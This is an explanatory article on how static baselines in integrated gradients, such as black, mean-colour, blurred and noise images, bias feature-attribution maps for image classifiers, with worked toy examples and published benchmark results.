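# How Static Baselines Distort Gradient-Based Feature Attribution in Neural Networks

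## What is a baseline, and why does gradient-based attribution need one?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for its share in that output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and the scores, arranged in the shape of the image, form an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map. Developers use these maps to find faults in a model. In medicine, a map can show a doctor which part of a retinal photograph led to a model's diagnosis. One popular method, integrated gradients, computes its scores by comparing the image with a second input, the baseline, which represents the absence of the features being explained.

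People usually choose the baseline by a simple rule, such as using a black image or a blurred copy of the picture. In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) argue that such rules introduce into the map assumptions about colour, texture and fine detail that the trained model does not contain. If they are right, a map can misrepresent what the model uses even when it is calculated correctly. Understanding how the choice of baseline could have this effect requires the calculation, which begins with the gradient.

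### The output and its gradient

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. The integrated gradients tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses a network called Inception V1. The network takes in 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each (150,528 numbers in all) and outputs 1,001 raw scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

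An attribution method explains one number at a time, so the user picks a class and then either its logit or its probability. A probability can rise because the logits of rival classes fall, so a map of the probability also gives credit to pixels that only lower those logits. The tutorial uses the probability, while Xplique's developers recommend that users of their attribution library explain the logit, taken before softmax. F(x) denotes the chosen number for the image x.

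The gradient of F with respect to one pixel value xᵢ, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which F changes when xᵢ changes very slightly and every other value stays fixed. In a linear model this rate is constant and equals the coefficient of xᵢ, and people regularly multiply coefficients by feature values to see what drove a prediction. In a neural network the gradient changes with the input, so it describes how F behaves only very close to the image. It can be zero there even for a feature on which the output depends entirely.

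Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, give about the smallest case possible, a network with one input and one ReLU. ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network is

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so using the gradient as the attribution assigns x no credit, even though x is the network's only input. Multiplying the gradient by the feature value does not help, since 2 × 0 is 0.

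This flattening is called saturation, and it also occurs outside toy functions. In TensorFlow's example, a black image brightens step by step into a photograph of a fireboat. The model's probability for "fireboat" largely levels off over the last two fifths of the brightening and ends at about 40 per cent. A gradient at the finished photograph is therefore taken where the curve is nearly flat.

The zero gradient is correct, since a small change to x would not change the output. The objection that x still mattered relies on comparing the actual input with another one, in which x is 0 and the output is also 0. Sundararajan and colleagues turn this objection into a requirement called sensitivity. If an input and a baseline differ in a single feature, and the model's outputs for the two differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. This requirement can't be stated without a baseline. They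 trace the idea to the way people assign blame, by asking what would have happened without the supposed cause.

### Integrated gradients

Their method collects gradients over the whole way from the baseline x′ to the image x. The way is a straight line, the path. At position α, a number between 0 and 1, the intermediate input is x′ + α(x − x′), which is the baseline at α = 0 and the image at α = 1. With a black baseline the intermediate inputs are darker versions of the photograph. The score of pixel value i is

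IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The bracket in front is the difference factor, which is the pixel value minus the baseline value. The integral is the average gradient along the path. The score is the product of the two, so it is zero when either is zero. This is a problem for pixels that match the baseline's colour, because they score zero however large their average gradient is.

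For the toy network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the difference factor is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is 1/2. The score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

The match follows from a general property called completeness: the scores of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). To derive it, let g(α) be the model's output at position α on the path, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

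g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The fundamental theorem of calculus states that the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 equals g(1) − g(0). Integrate the right-hand side term by term, and each term turns into IGᵢ(x). Hence

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The kinks that ReLUs put into the function don't invalidate the derivation as long as the function is continuous and the kinks take up no length on the path. The derivation also shows that the difference factor comes from the chain rule, as the rate at which pixel i changes along the path. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) make the same point in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*.

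Completeness holds for any baseline, so it cannot be used to choose a good one. In the toy network with an input of 2, a baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 or more gives a score of 0 because the whole path lies where the function is flat. Both scores satisfy completeness, even though a baseline in the saturated region brings back the failure that the method was meant to fix.

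Completeness also doesn't determine how several features share the total. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight path x₁ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients gives it the whole rise of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. Another method, Shapley–Shubik, switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all the orders, which gives each feature 1/2. Both answers add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is "somewhat subjective". They justify the straight line with a theorem about symmetry. Among methods that integrate along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that are interchangeable in the function and equal to each other in both the baseline and the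 input.

### The sum used in practice

For a real network nobody works out the integral exactly. Software takes m steps along the path and averages the gradients it finds there:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with k running from 1 to m

With ten steps on the toy network, the gradient is 1 at the first four points (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and 0 at the other six, counting the kink at 1 as flat. The estimate is 2 × 4/10 = 0.8, which is a fifth too low. Fifty steps give 0.96 and a hundred give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5 per cent, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

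Completeness provides a check on the approximation. If the sum of the scores is far from F(x) − F(x′), more steps are needed. Google Cloud reports this gap with every explanation from its Vertex service and advises users to adjust their settings when it exceeds 0.05. Choi and colleagues derive a bound on the error of the sum. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of steps, and it grows with the distance between baseline and image and with how sharply the output curves along the path. Their proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which is not true at the kinks of a ReLU network.

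Using more steps removes this numerical error but doesn't fix a badly chosen baseline. The check compares the scores with an output difference that depends on the baseline, so a map can pass with any baseline.

Gradient times input, an older method borrowed from linear modelling, also uses a baseline, although its formula doesn't show one. Setting m = 1 and x′ = 0 in the sum above gives that formula, xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ. The method is therefore integrated gradients from a zero baseline in a single step, with its only gradient taken at the input, the saturated end of the path.

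DeepLIFT, a method from 2016, compares each neuron's activation on the image with its activation on an explicit reference input. It passes these differences back through the network in place of the slopes a gradient method would use. The differences can be nonzero even when the network's output is flat around the image. However, Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks with identical outputs for every input, because the chain rule fails for finite differences.

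DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are still similar. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), one version of DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients as the input increments become small. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) notes that both methods leave the choice of baseline to the user, apart from suggesting zeros for images.

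### What the 2017 paper asks of a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues want the model's score at the baseline to be near zero. Completeness then gives Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) ≈ F(x), so the user can treat the map as a division of the output itself, without keeping the baseline in mind.

They see that a score of zero is not enough. A tiny, carefully designed perturbation can make a picture of a microscope score zero for "elephant", but a map that used this picture as its baseline could contain artefacts of the altered microscope. They therefore also ask that a baseline convey "a complete absence of signal", so that whatever shows up in the map belongs to the image being explained.

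For object recognition, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a black image as the baseline and reports that it scores near zero. The paper says that an image of pure noise signifies the absence of objects equally well, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, it replaces each word's embedding (the list of numbers by which the network represents the word) with a vector of zeros. This baseline is not a valid input, because no word has that embedding. The paper justifies it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so in the limit unimportance corresponds to zero.

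A baseline should have a near-zero score and contain no signal, but running the model can only test the first requirement. Anyone can run it on a black image and read the score. The paper treats a black image as lacking signal because people would intuitively regard it that way. For text, there was at least an argument based on what training does to the network. The paper leaves open whether an image classifier also treats black as an absence of signal.

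### The common baselines, and what "static" means

Practitioners have tried many baselines to represent missing features. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* lists black images, white images and the average of the two as common choices in image classification. Sarpong and Commey add the mean of the data and a blurred copy of the image, and Sturmfels and colleagues compare blur, two types of noise and a "maximum distance" image.

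| Baseline | Rule | Same for every image? |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white | Every value sits at the bottom, or the top, of its range | Yes |
| Mean colour | Every pixel takes one average colour | Yes, if the average is over the training set; no, if it is over the image |
| Dataset mean image | Each pixel takes its average over the training images at that position | Yes |
| Blurred copy | Each pixel becomes a weighted average of itself and its neighbours | No |
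| Uniform noise | Each value is a random draw from the valid range | No, each draw differs |
| Gaussian noise | Random noise shifts each value of the image itself | No |
| Maximum distance | Each value goes to whichever end of its range lies farther away | No |

The right-hand column concerns the term "static", which the literature defines in two ways. Haug and colleagues call a baseline method static if it returns the same baseline for every input, and dynamic otherwise. By that definition, the black image is static and the blurred copy is dynamic, because it changes with the input. Choi and colleagues instead apply "static" to the function that produces the baseline. A constant, an average and a blur are all static in this sense because someone fixed the rule beforehand, unlike a baseline found by optimisation for the particular model and image.

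A baseline can be static in either sense without being static in the other. Haug and colleagues also discuss a "neutral" baseline that lies on the model's decision boundary, where its prediction switches from one class to another. They class it as static because one such point can serve for all inputs. It is not static in the other sense, because finding the boundary requires using the model.

From here on, "static" describes, as it does for Choi and colleagues, a rule that is fixed in advance and does not depend on the model, though it may depend on the image. This sense is more useful when the concern is assumptions that come from outside the model. A blur rule relies on the assumption that smooth regions carry no information, and this assumption is the same for every photograph, however much the blurred copies differ.

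### What software fills in

When a user doesn't specify a baseline, attribution software nearly always uses zeros. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the documentation for a widely used PyTorch library, lists a default of zero for every input value and 50 steps. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients* lists the same defaults for TensorFlow models. Xplique also defaults to a baseline value of 0.0 and 50 steps, while PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients* defaults to zeros and 20 steps. Google Cloud's Vertex service also defaults to zeros and suggests 50 steps to users who are unsure.

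Google offers alternative baselines, but users have to know there is a baseline to change. Google Cloud advises using random pixel values if the training images contain a lot of black and white, and otherwise using a black and a white baseline together. Google's region-based method XRAI already runs integrated gradients from both black and white baselines and offers a blurred baseline as an option, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*.

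The colour of an all-zero baseline depends on how the model's images are preprocessed. Google Cloud equates zero with black for image data, which is correct when pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do in TensorFlow's tutorial. Many image pipelines first subtract the average colour of the training set, which makes an all-zero image that average colour. If the pipeline rescales values to run from −1 to 1, zero is mid-grey. The choice of baseline affects the attributions. In Seldon's *Integrated gradients for a ResNet model trained on Imagenet dataset*, black parts of a cat photograph always score zero with a black baseline, and a baseline of random noise can give a considerably different map of the same photograph.

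## Why do black, white and mean-colour baselines hide parts of an object?

In Seldon's cat photograph, the black parts of the cat scored zero because the baseline was black too. A baseline of any single colour gives pixels of that colour a score of zero and shrinks the scores of pixels with a similar colour.

### Pixels at or near the baseline's colour

At position α on the path, pixel i has the value x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If xᵢ equals x′ᵢ, this value stays the same from baseline to image, so integrated gradients never compares the image with one in which that pixel is different, and the pixel's score is zero. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), by two of the method's inventors, describes this zero as a mathematical guarantee that holds for any architecture and parameters.

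When a pixel is close to the baseline colour, its score shrinks in proportion to the difference. Suppose a dark pixel has the value 0.02, a bright one has the value 0.90, and both have the same average gradient. With a black baseline, the bright pixel scores 0.90/0.02 = 45 times as much. Choi and colleagues describe this as a colour bias, an assumption that near-black features are unimportant. The difference factors below show how this effect changes with the baseline.

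| Pixel value | Black baseline (0) | Mid-grey baseline (0.5) | White baseline (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.48 | −0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The minus signs mean that the pixel gets darker from baseline to image. If darkening it raises the output, its gradient is also negative, so the score is positive.

A baseline can hide part of a colour pixel by matching some of its three values. Pure red is (1, 0, 0), so only its red value differs from black. The green and blue values score zero, even if adding a little green would strongly change the model's output.

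Pixels that match the baseline receive no credit, so by completeness the pixels that differ from it must account for the whole total. In an example from *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), a black baseline leaves the centre of a photographed black beetle unmarked and highlights bright background pixels instead. Such a map could easily mislead someone checking whether the model relies on the background.

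### A contrast detector

A model with two pixels is enough to isolate the effect. Let

F(x) = x₂ − x₁

The output is high when the left pixel is dark and the right pixel is bright, and it is 1 for the image x = (0, 1). The gradient is −1 for x₁ and +1 for x₂ at every input, so there is no saturation, and a single step gives the exact integral.

| Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
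| Black, (0, 0) | (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 | (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 | 1 |
| White, (1, 1) | (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 | (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5) | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 | 1 |

All three maps are complete, and all three baselines meet the requirements of the 2017 paper, since the model outputs 0 for each of them and a uniform image contains no contrast to detect. Yet the black baseline gives all the credit to the bright pixel, and the white baseline gives it all to the dark one. In general, a uniform baseline of brightness c gives the dark pixel a score of c and the bright pixel a score of 1 − c, so the choice of c determines how the credit is split.

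With the black baseline, a user would conclude that the dark pixel had no effect on the output, even though turning that pixel white would change the output from 1 to 0.

Mid-grey looks fairer here only because the two pixels happen to be equally far from it. For the image (0.5, 1), the output is 0.5 and a mid-grey baseline gives the scores (0, 0.5), so the grey pixel scores zero even though the model hasn't changed.

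### Zero, black and the mean colour

Which colour a default baseline of zeros hides depends on the preprocessing. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually receive normalised values. For each colour channel, the pipeline subtracts the training set's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ)/σ

Normalisation converts each pixel value x to z = (x − μ)/σ, so an all-zero input is the mean colour and black is −μ/σ. For example, if one channel has μ = 0.45 and σ = 0.225, black is −2 and zero is a medium tone.

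Normalising the input doesn't change the attribution map as long as the baseline is the same picture. A step of one unit in the normalised value z is a step of σ units in the pixel value x, so normalising divides the difference between input and baseline by σ and multiplies the gradient by σ, and the two changes cancel. But an array of zeros is black in raw pixel values and the mean colour in normalised values, so the same baseline code hides black fur in one pipeline and medium-toned fur in another.

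Gradient times input, which has an implicit baseline of zero, is also affected. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests attribution methods on computer-rendered scenes of simple objects on a grey surface, using pixel values from 0 to 1 without centring them. It predicts that subtracting the mean would have brought the grey background close to zero, removed most of its score, and probably improved the results of gradient times input.

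Papers vary in how clearly they specify the baseline's colour. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) lists zero, black and the training-data average as three separate baselines. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) specifies a uniformly black image. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) uses zeros, calls that standard practice and leaves sensitivity to the baseline for future work.

"Mean" is also ambiguous, because the baseline can be a single mean colour or a mean image. A single colour hides matching pixels anywhere in the picture, while a mean image hides only pixels that match the average at their own position. If most training photographs have bright sky at the top and darker ground below, their mean image does too, so it hides an ordinary sky, but a patch of the same colour lower down can still receive attribution.

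Suppose the baseline for the contrast detector is the mean image (0.2, 0.7), which is darker on the left because training images tend to be. For the image (0, 1), the scores are 0.2 and 0.3. They add up to only 0.5 because the baseline already has half of the image's contrast, and the model outputs 0.5 for it. An image identical to the mean image would score zero everywhere, although the model would still output 0.5.

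Something similar happens outside vision. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies integrated gradients to Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables show little importance near the centre of the system's range. The difference factor would produce that pattern for states near the mean even if the model were just as sensitive there as elsewhere.

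### Dark objects in photographs

The best-known illustrations are in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, where Sturmfels and colleagues explain the predictions of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, on correctly classified photographs. The attribution map for a killer whale leaves out the animal's black parts. In an interactive figure, readers choose the baseline's colour from the photograph, and pixels of that colour disappear from the map even where they belong to the main object. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) give the same problem with black pixels as a reason to use expected gradients, which averages over many baselines.

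In medical images, the colour that a baseline hides can be the diagnostic sign. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained networks to distinguish melanoma from two other kinds of skin lesion. They rejected a black baseline because black is strongly associated with melanoma. If a lesion pixel has the value 0.1 and the skin around it 0.8, a black baseline gives the skin eight times the weight of the lesion, even though the lesion is where a doctor would want the map to be most sensitive.

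Margeloiu and colleagues draw this conclusion from the formula. Their published maps use noise baselines, so the size of the effect on their networks is unknown. Their pipeline also normalises images with ImageNet's mean and standard deviation, so a user who accepted a default baseline of zeros would get ImageNet's mean colour. That baseline would not hide the darkest lesions, but it could hide medium-toned skin or lesions.

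Choi and colleagues use ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with standard types of image corruption, to look for the bias. They compute integrated gradients from a black baseline for photographs with altered brightness or saturation. The maps miss dark features such as a boat's hull and the top of a boot.

These pictures fit the colour explanation but are a weak test of it. Adding 0.2 to every value turns pixels of 0.02 and 0.70 into 0.22 and 0.90, so the brighter pixel's value falls from 35 times the darker one's to about four times. Brightening should therefore make a dark hull easier to find. More saturation can do the opposite, because it pushes a coloured pixel's weaker channels towards zero. Comparing scores for the same photographs before and after the change would separate these effects better than looking at the maps.

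Most of this evidence is visual. Under the formula, a black pixel must score zero against a black baseline, but we can't tell from a photograph of a whale whether the network used the black skin. It may have relied mainly on the white patches, in which case the map would be roughly right by accident.

### How large is the measured effect?

The difference factor can shape a map independently of the model, and a dispute over handwritten digits gives one measure of how much. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks, which would seriously discredit an explanation method.

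Sundararajan and Taly traced much of the similarity to the black baseline. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit image are black. With that baseline, those pixels score zero for every network, so any two maps of the same digit agree on them and the rank correlation between the maps approaches 1. When Sundararajan and Taly kept only the non-black pixels, the correlation fell sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, but levelled off at around 0.4.

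The remaining correlation also appeared without a network. Multiplying the pixel values by two separate sets of random numbers gave two sets of scores whose absolute values had an average correlation of 0.424. The brightness of the digit, which enters through the difference factor, was enough to make two unrelated sets of scores look moderately alike.

When the scores kept their signs, the correlation between trained and randomised networks fell to zero, so the similarity that the baseline creates is in the size of the scores, not their sign. Many published maps, including those of Sturmfels and colleagues and Margeloiu and colleagues, show only absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues later included their study in a longer paper that addresses these objections.

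Kapishnikov and colleagues measured the effect of adding a white baseline to the black one. Their test starts with a blurred photograph, sharpens the areas that an attribution map ranks highest, and records how much of the original class probability returns. The score is the area under the resulting curve. On ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the score rose from 0.515 with the black baseline alone to 0.575 with both. A random ranking of pixels scored 0.445, so adding white nearly doubled the margin over chance. On an Inception network, the score rose from 0.530 to 0.601.

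Hidden dark pixels may not explain the whole gain from adding a white baseline to a black one, because combining two maps can also cancel noise. Four random baselines did better than black and white together on ResNet-50, scoring 0.623, and slightly worse on Inception, scoring 0.595. On a separate test of how well the maps located objects, adding white raised the area under the curve only from 0.710 to 0.729.

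Kapishnikov and colleagues justify using black and white baselines together by noting that a pixel's distances from black and from white always add up to 1, which gives every pixel an equal chance to score. That is true of absolute distances, but the formula uses signed ones. In a linear model where a pixel has the coefficient w, the two scores are wx and w(x − 1). Their average is w(x − 0.5), the same score a mid-grey baseline would give, so a mid-grey pixel gets a score of zero. In a real network the average gradients on the two paths differ, so the two scores usually don't cancel completely, but equal treatment is still not guaranteed.

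*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* reports the largest difference between baselines. Its dataset pairs rendered scenes with questions, including 39,761 simple questions that each concern a single object, for instance the material of a small cyan sphere. A mask marks that object's pixels. For questions that the network answers correctly, the test measures the share of the attribution map's total score that falls inside the mask. Integrated gradients scored 0.27 with a black baseline, below the plain gradient's 0.49. It scored 0.71 with the training set's mean colour and slightly less with the mean image.

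However, these scenes favour the mean colour because their background is grey. A grey baseline hides the background, so most of the attribution goes to the objects. That is correct for this task, since the background carries no information about the answer. The result shows that a baseline can change an attribution map drastically, but it doesn't show that the mean colour is a better choice for photographs in general. Some of the objects are also grey, and an average over objects of all colours can hide worse results on the grey ones.

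*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) finds a sizeable difference between baselines on ordinary photographs. It compares them on 500 ImageNet images with the classifier ResNet-18, using a measure called DiffID. DiffID combines a test that restores pixels in order of attribution with one that removes them, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean-colour baseline | Blurred baseline |
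|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

For ordinary integrated gradients, switching from a zero baseline to the mean colour raises the score by 74 per cent. The zero baseline is probably black, since the mean colour appears separately. The guided and spectral methods each replace the straight path with a different one. The guided method scores best with the mean colour, while the spectral method scores best with zero. A poor result with zeros therefore depends on the path from the baseline to the image as well as on the colour.

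Other recent papers report that attributions vary with the baseline, but they don't isolate colour as the cause. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) reports that black, white, blurred and random baselines often produce inconsistent explanations. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier comparisons in brain imaging, geoscience and image classification in which the choice of baseline changed the attributions.

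### Should the baseline's colour earn credit?

There is a good case for ignoring pixels that match the baseline, because a baseline stands for absence and an absent feature should get no credit. If black means "nothing here", zero is the correct score for a black pixel. Sturmfels and colleagues note that the method's inventors recognised this blindness to the baseline's colour, and that it is central to what a baseline means.

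Giving no credit to a feature that matches the baseline is reasonable when the baseline value means that something is absent. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution on molecular graphs, uses a baseline in which all node and edge features are zero. It justifies this choice on the ground that all 14 of its networks predict that no pattern is present in such an input. If zero also encodes the lack of a property, as it does in many such representations, then a node without the property has nothing to receive credit for.

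A baseline that gives a neutral prediction can still hide pixels the model relies on. The contrast detector outputs 0 for a black image, yet it relies on one pixel being black. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose black pixels very likely help the model recognise it but receive no attribution with a black baseline. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that a black baseline hides the black regions of a target object, and that other baselines hide regions similar to them. A zero baseline can cause the same problem in tabular data, for example when zero is a fatal blood-sugar reading.

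A pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero, which is wrong when the pixel's colour is evidence for the class. Empty black areas can be evidence, just as black objects can. In MNIST, for example, the gaps on the left side of a handwritten 3 are black, and they help to distinguish it from an 8. One way to check whether the model uses dark pixels is to give them another plausible colour and run the model again. If the class score drops, the model was using their darkness, and their zero attribution is wrong.

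This failure doesn't violate the sensitivity requirement, which applies only to features that differ between the image and the baseline. The requirement therefore doesn't cover pixels that match the baseline.

Morasso and colleagues separate the two factors in the formula, a pixel's difference from the baseline and the gradients accumulated along the path, which can help to find hidden pixels. When a pixel scores zero, a small average gradient means that it had little influence along that path, while a large one means that it scored zero because it matched the baseline and is worth examining further. The average gradient can't replace the score, because without the difference factor the values no longer add up to the change in the output.

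## What do blurred and noisy baselines assume about texture and detail?

Using a blurred baseline assumes that smooth areas of an image are uninformative, and using a noise baseline assumes that neighbouring pixels are unrelated. Both baselines vary from pixel to pixel, so they don't hide one particular colour from the attribution as a single-colour baseline does. Blur is also intuitive, because a heavily blurred photograph is visibly missing information. Sturmfels and colleagues used it in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, taking the idea from Fong and Vedaldi, who had used blur to delete parts of images in their own explanation method.

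### What remains after subtracting a blur

With a blurred baseline, the difference factor is the image minus its blurred copy, so it measures how much each pixel differs from the weighted average of its surroundings. It is zero in the middle of a flat area and on an even ramp from dark to light, where the darker neighbours on one side cancel the brighter ones on the other. It is large at edges and in fine texture. Subtracting the blurred copy is a high-pass filter, which keeps patterns that repeat over a few pixels (high frequencies) and removes those that change slowly across the picture.

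For a Gaussian blur, whose weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ pixels, the filter has a simple form. Let f be the frequency of a pattern in cycles per pixel, and X(f) its strength in the image. Blurring multiplies X(f) by exp(−2π²σ²f²), so the strength left in the difference factor is

D(f) = (1 − exp(−2π²σ²f²)) × X(f)

The multiplier is 0 at f = 0 and approaches 1 as f grows. With a wider blur, slower patterns also survive:

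| Pattern repeats every | σ = 2 | σ = 5 | σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 pixels | 18% | 71% | 100% |
| 100 pixels | 1% | 5% | 55% |

Sturmfels and colleagues used σ = 20 in their tests and call the choice "somewhat arbitrary". As σ grows, the blurred copy approaches a single flat colour, the average of the image (*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, 2024). A very wide blur is therefore a mean-colour baseline and hides pixels of that colour, while a narrow blur hides smooth areas of any colour.

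For every σ, the multiplier is 0 at zero frequency because blurring moves brightness between pixels without changing the total. The difference factors therefore sum to zero across the image, apart from small effects at the borders.

### A model that only measures brightness

One way to blur a row of four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1), is to average each pixel with its two neighbours, repeating the end values where a neighbour is missing.

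| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred baseline | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Difference factor | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Suppose the model adds up the brightness of the pixels, F(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄. Every gradient is 1, so each pixel's score equals its difference factor. The two bright pixels contribute equally to the output of 2, yet one scores 1/3 and the other scores 0. The scores total zero even though the model uses only brightness. This satisfies completeness, because the model also outputs 2 for the blurred copy.

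This baseline fails the 2017 paper's requirement of a near-zero score, so running the model on it is enough to reveal the problem. A wider blur wouldn't help, because the total brightness would still be 2.

Blur works much better with an edge detector, F(x) = x₃ − x₂. The model outputs 1 for the image and 1/3 for the blurred copy, and the two edge pixels each receive an attribution of 1/3. A black baseline would give the bright pixel 1 and the dark pixel 0, as it did for the contrast detector.

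Whether a blurred baseline is a good choice therefore depends on what the network uses. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, argue that the information in images and sound almost always lies in edges, textures or frequencies, and never in a single pixel. That fairly describes much of what image classifiers use, but colour over a wide area can matter too. Suppose a network tells lemons from limes by colour. A blurred lemon is still yellow, so the inside of the fruit would get little credit, and the score for "lemon" might barely fall when the image is blurred.

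In some tasks, the baseline should represent missing detail. Super-resolution networks add detail to coarse images, and *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps* (2020) uses a blurred baseline to represent the missing high-frequency components. Blurring suits this task because the user wants to know which pixels helped the network produce the detail.

### Photographs that are already blurred

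The difference factor can keep only detail that is in the image. If the photograph is already blurred, the blurred baseline is nearly the same picture.

If the blurred row (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) is the image, blurring it again gives the baseline (1/9, 1/3, 2/3, 8/9). The difference factor is now (−1/9, 0, 0, 1/9), which is zero at the two middle pixels and has a largest value of 1/9, down from 1/3. The edge detector outputs 1/3 for both image and baseline, so there is no change in output to distribute. Every pixel scores zero, although the model still responds to the edge.

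Suppose a photograph has a Gaussian blur that multiplies the strength of a pattern by u. A baseline that adds a second blur of the same width multiplies the original strength by u², so the difference factor keeps u(1 − u) of it, which is never more than a quarter. The difference factor lacks fine patterns because the photograph already lacks them, and it lacks broad patterns because they survive both blurs and cancel in the subtraction.

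Choi and colleagues looked for this effect in ImageNet-C photographs with Gaussian blur and defocus blur, the kind a badly focused lens produces. With a blurred baseline, integrated gradients gave overly smooth maps that missed meaningful features. The researchers attribute this to saturation as well as the smoothed texture. Their evidence is a set of example maps without scores, and blurring a photograph also changes the information available to the network. Running a second baseline on the same photographs and reporting F(x) − F(x′) for each baseline would show how much the choice of baseline contributes to the missed features.

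The same filter explains both their description of the maps as too smooth and Sturmfels and colleagues' finding that the blurred baseline is "biased to highlight high-frequency information", though the two seem to contradict each other. On a sharp photograph, the filter passes edges and fine texture, which dominate the map. A blurred photograph has hardly any fine detail to pass, so its map is faint and smooth.

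A sharp photograph and its blurred baseline can also produce nearly the same output, which leaves little to distribute among the pixels. Choi and colleagues point out that a model trained on blurred copies of its images may be at least as confident about a blurred baseline as about the original. If the class probability is 0.80 for the image and 0.82 for the baseline, the scores must add up to −0.02. The map can still look normal because plotting software usually rescales the scores. Sturmfels and colleagues, for example, cap their absolute scores at the 99th percentile of the map, which makes a map of tiny scores as bright as a map of large ones.

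### Noise baselines and speckle

Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the value 0.6 and an average gradient of 1, and a uniform noise baseline draws 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Their difference factors are 0.5 and −0.3, which are also their scores because the average gradient is 1. The first pixel appears to support the class and the second to oppose it, although they differ only in their baseline values.

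A baseline drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 produces speckle across the image. For a pixel with value v, the difference factor (input minus baseline) averages v − 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so for mid-toned pixels the random part is larger than the average. A single draw can also hide pixels whose values it nearly matches, as Sturmfels and colleagues note. For most pixel values, the baseline has a 10 per cent chance of landing within 0.05. In an image with 150,528 values, about 15,000 would be nearly hidden, in different places each time.

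A Gaussian noise baseline is x′ = x + ε, where ε is the noise, so the difference factor is −ε, which does not depend on the image. Anything recognisable in a map from one draw of noise must therefore come from the gradients, and the noise multiplies each gradient by a random number.

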